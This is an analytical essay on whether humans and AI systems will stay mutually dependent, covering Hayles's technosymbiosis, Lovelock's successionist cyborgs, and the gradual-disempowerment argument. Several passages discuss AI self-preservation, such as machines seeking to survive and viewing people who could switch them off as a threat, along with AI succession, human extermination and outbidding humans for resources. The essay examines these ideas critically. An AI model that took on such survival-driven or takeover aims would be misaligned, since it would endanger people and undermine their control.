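In *Technosymbiosis*, Hayles (2023) proposed the title word as a better metaphor for people's relations with AI. It refers to the intertwined evolution of humans and intelligent machines. She wanted a metaphor that connected the growing power of computers with the environmental crisis and did not put humans at the centre. She mostly uses it for relationships that benefit both sides, but she told The Good Robot that it "includes the possibility of harm as well".

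Hayles's argument that humans and AI systems already depend on each other draws on the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. They noticed that in major evolutionary transitions, entities that once reproduced alone often come to reproduce only as parts of something larger, as the ancestors of mitochondria did. Hayles thinks this is starting to happen to human societies. A couple can still have a baby without a computer, but a modern society can't maintain its present size without computer-controlled food deliveries, electricity grids and communications.

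This describes rich societies well, but it doesn't show that the dependence will last or that it runs equally in both directions. Hayles says the only thing she is confident of about the future is that humans and AIs will evolve together, "barring environmental collapse and assuming continuing technosymbiosis". The difficult question is whether the symbiosis will continue, and her second condition assumes that it will. Most of her conclusion follows from that assumption, because humans and AIs will remain closely linked if their symbiosis continues.

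### Lovelock's partners in cooling the Earth

The British scientist James Lovelock gave a more hopeful answer in *Novacene*, which he published in 2019, the year he turned 100. He was already famous for the Gaia hypothesis, which he developed with Margulis. It holds that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the Earth fit for life.

The London Review of Books article *Our Cyborg Progeny* describes Daisyworld, a computer model that Lovelock and Andrew Watson built in 1983 to show how life could regulate a planet's temperature without anyone planning it. Black daisies absorb heat, so they thrive while the model's sun is weak and warm the planet as they spread. As the sun grows hotter, white daisies do better, and they cool the planet by reflecting light. The temperature therefore stays fairly steady. Lovelock thought that life on Earth had done something similar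 while the sun's output rose by about 20 per cent over 3.5 billion years.

Lovelock expected AI systems to evolve into "cyborgs", beings made entirely of engineered materials that design and build themselves. According to Penguin Random House's summary of his book *Novacene*, they would think 10,000 times faster than people and regard us as we regard plants. But they would also need a cool planet. Lovelock put the limit for both humans and cyborgs at about 50 degrees Celsius and thought the Earth relied on organic life to stay below it, so the cyborgs would have to keep organic life going. "Gaia will keep the peace," he wrote in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from the book.

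The weak point in Lovelock's argument is that cyborgs could need organic life without needing humans. Forests and plankton take carbon out of the air, while people have been adding it. The London Review of Books makes this objection and suggests that the cyborgs might keep people around out of nostalgia. When Science Focus asked Lovelock why the cyborgs would need us, he answered that humans contribute "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level", though he also expected cyborgs to be far more intelligent than humans.

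Lovelock thought cyborgs could cool the planet with mirrors that reflect sunlight, so they might not need forests for long either. *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (Powell, 2019) reports his view that machines, which have no use for oxygen, might later replace plants with electronic equivalents, such as trees that bear batteries instead of fruit. Oxygen levels would then fall. Lovelock thought that "eventually, organic Gaia will probably die" and did not imagine that the cyborgs would grieve for us.

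The partnership he describes is a stage on the way to succession. In the extract he hopes that humans can enjoy "a peaceful retirement" during the first part of the change, and says that the cyborgs will need us "initially at least". He thought people should be proud as well as sad to have prepared the way for new minds. He is therefore a successionist, though a gentle one, and his book gives no reason to expect that mutual need will protect humanity permanently.

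### Why Hayles expects something worse

Hayles calls Lovelock's prediction "wistful". She thinks intelligent machines free of human commands are unlikely to want people as partners, and far more likely to "try to exterminate humans as soon as possible". Her reason is that humans have already heated the planet, so a machine that wanted it cool would be unlikely to choose them as helpers.

That is a good reason not to choose people as partners but a weak reason to kill them. Someone whose plumber floods the kitchen will hire a different plumber, but has no reason to kill the first. Machines that cared about the climate could also shut down coal plants, or put up the mirrors and leave us alone. Hayles could give a stronger reason. In an interview on the unSILOed podcast (*Episode 649*), she says that AI systems seem to be evolving towards the same purpose as living things, which is to survive.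 A machine that wanted to survive might well see people who could switch it off as a danger, but whether it attacked them would depend on what else it wanted and whether it expected to win.

Her prediction can be reconciled with her hopes for symbiosis, although the two seem at odds. The prediction is about machines that have escaped human influence, while the hopes are about what people should try to build while they still have some. BSLS says she recommends a collaborative attitude, in which people let AI systems pursue the subjects the systems find interesting and turn down the others. She told The Good Robot that AI could be a "game-changing technology" if it develops well. She also treats optimism partly as a duty, and says that people who think nothing can be done will "party until the apocalypse".

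However, the prediction conflicts with Hayles's claim that the two evolutionary paths are now "inextricably entangled". A machine that depended on people to run its power stations would destroy itself by exterminating them. Extermination makes sense only for a machine that can already survive without people. If she thinks extermination is likely, she must also think that the interdependence she describes is likely to be temporary.

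### What each side needs now

For the moment AI systems depend heavily on people. Electricity use is one measure of their physical needs. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of all electricity, and expected the amount to more than double by 2030. The estimate covers all data centres, so AI accounts for only part of it. It also does not measure how much human work AI systems need, since a solar farm maintained by robots could supply the same power with nobody there.

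Chips are a better example of dependence on people. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and manufacturers melt the silicon for these chips in crucibles of very pure quartz. Much of that quartz comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene flooded the area in September 2024, the mines stopped, and they could restart only because people repaired the roads and power lines. AI companies also need people to write and grade examples. In January 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour labelling violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could train its systems to avoid it.

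AI systems could need some people without needing humanity as a whole. If AI systems ran an economy that required a million miners, engineers and electricians, they would have a reason to look after those workers, and perhaps their families and doctors, but not the other eight billion people.

People depend on computers too. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Technicians had to restart many of the machines by hand, so the failure also showed how much computers depend on people. Most of what failed was ordinary software, though, and an institution that needs computers may still be able to work without AI.

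There is some evidence of a more specific dependence on AI. A study published in a medical journal in August 2025 looked at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22 per cent of those done without it a few months afterwards. The study compared two periods and was not an experiment, so something else may have changed as well. But the result is what one would expect if doctors had begun to lose a skill they no longer practised.

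AI developers also use their own models to build the next ones, which affects how long AI development will depend on people. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average they said they used its model Claude in about 60 per cent of their work, and that it made them about 50 per cent more productive. Yet more than half said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. They tended to keep design decisions and anything that required taste or knowledge of the company. Models have improved a great deal since, so the share that people can hand over has almost certainly grown.

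Self-reports like these can mislead. In early 2025, the research organisation METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, allowing AI tools on only some of the tasks. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Newer tools may not slow programmers down, but the experiment shows that people can be badly wrong about how much a machine is helping them, even when they use it every day.

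Stefan Herbrechter's remark that AI is "still pretty 'stupid' in many respects" allows for exceptions, and the exceptions are now large. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Polish study gives some support to his worry about growing dependence, since the doctors may have become worse at working without AI, though they did not become more like machines, as he had feared.

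### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most developed account of what happens when one side stops needing the other. They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people take deliberate action, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because these institutions can't run without human work. They think people overlook this second reason because they have never seen an economy or government that could run without them.

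A nurse buys a coffee on her way to work. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because they want her money, and she has money because a hospital needs her. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and labour has received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If AI could do her job and most others for less, workers would no longer receive most of the money, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want.

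Governments also need people as taxpayers, and as officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil money and have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position, and with automated police and weapons it would also have less to fear from a revolt. Dependence on people has also limited harmful cultural movements. A movement that destroyed its own followers used to die out with them, but machines could keep spreading its ideas after they were gone.

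Kulveit and colleagues argue against relying on these institutions to correct one another. For example, they say that taxing AI companies to pay every citizen an income would only move the problem, because citizens who once paid for the government would then depend on it for their food. The companies could also use their wealth to influence the government and public opinion.

This could happen without AI systems plotting against people. Each system could do what its owner asked while firms and governments adopted AI to keep up with their rivals. The result might be "relative disempowerment", in which people are comfortable but have little say. In the worse case, "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford what they need to live.

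*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any machine gaining it. Suppose a city lets software run its housing office and dismisses the staff who understood the rules. If the council later votes to house large families first and nobody can make the system do it, the council has lost control of housing, even though the software has no goals of its own and has seized no power.

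The argument for gradual disempowerment has some gaps. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume AI will progress without interruption and people will never challenge it. Governments also don't always neglect people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it had built strong institutions long before it found oil. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that neither case is a full test, since pensioners have children who work and most Norwegians still have jobs and pay taxes. Nobody has seen a state that needed no human work. The argument shows that people would lose an important safeguard and would be unwise to rely on votes alone to replace it, but it doesn't show that votes would fail.

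The kind of dependence also matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rejects the idea that dependence always leads to disempowerment and says the danger is permanently losing the means to change course. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) likewise says that deferring to an AI need not be a problem. A patient who takes an AI's advice but can get a second opinion has lost very little. According to the same study, people are likely to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI working alone. If such teams win because their human members approve whatever the AI suggests, official figures could still show many people at work long after those people had stopped making decisions.

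### If the need ends

Humans and horses shaped each other for thousands of years. People bred horses for strength and temper, and horses changed how people farmed, traded and fought. In the early twentieth century the United States had more than 25 million horses and mules. By 1960 it had about three million, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work despite this long shared history.

If humans and AI systems stopped needing each other, it would still be true that people and technologies formed each other, because that claim is about the past. Even Karen Barad's stronger view, that things do not exist before their relations, concerns how things come about and not how long they will need each other. But the claim that people and technologies will always evolve together would be false. David Roden's "disconnection" is such a case, in which something that came out of the human system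 begins to act outside it.

What one party owes another doesn't depend on whether it needs them. A mill owner may need his workers and treat them terribly, while a grown woman who no longer needs her father may still owe him a great deal. So if AI systems stopped needing people, they would not gain a right to get rid of them. People's wish to live and their consent would matter as much as before. But people would lose a practical protection, because AI systems that need people have a reason to keep them alive even if they don't care about them.

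We can judge whether interdependence is likely to last partly by looking at what happens when one side is missing. It would be a good sign if hospitals, banks and ministries regularly ran for a week without AI and coped, since people who can do without AI are better placed to set the terms on which they use it. It would also be a good sign if governments sometimes withdrew AI systems that had served people badly, and if machines kept depending on skills that large numbers of people in many countries had. AI's total electricity use would be a poor indicator, because it could rise whether or not people still ran the power stations.

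The clearest evidence against lasting interdependence would be a chain of mines, power stations and chip factories that could maintain and copy itself without human workers. Other signs would probably come earlier. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, how many major company decisions AI systems make, and how much money they spend without supervision. Another possible measure is the share of government revenue that comes from taxing wages. If that share fell close to zero while staff forgot how to do the work, people would depend on AI systems more than ever, even though the systems and their owners hardly needed them.
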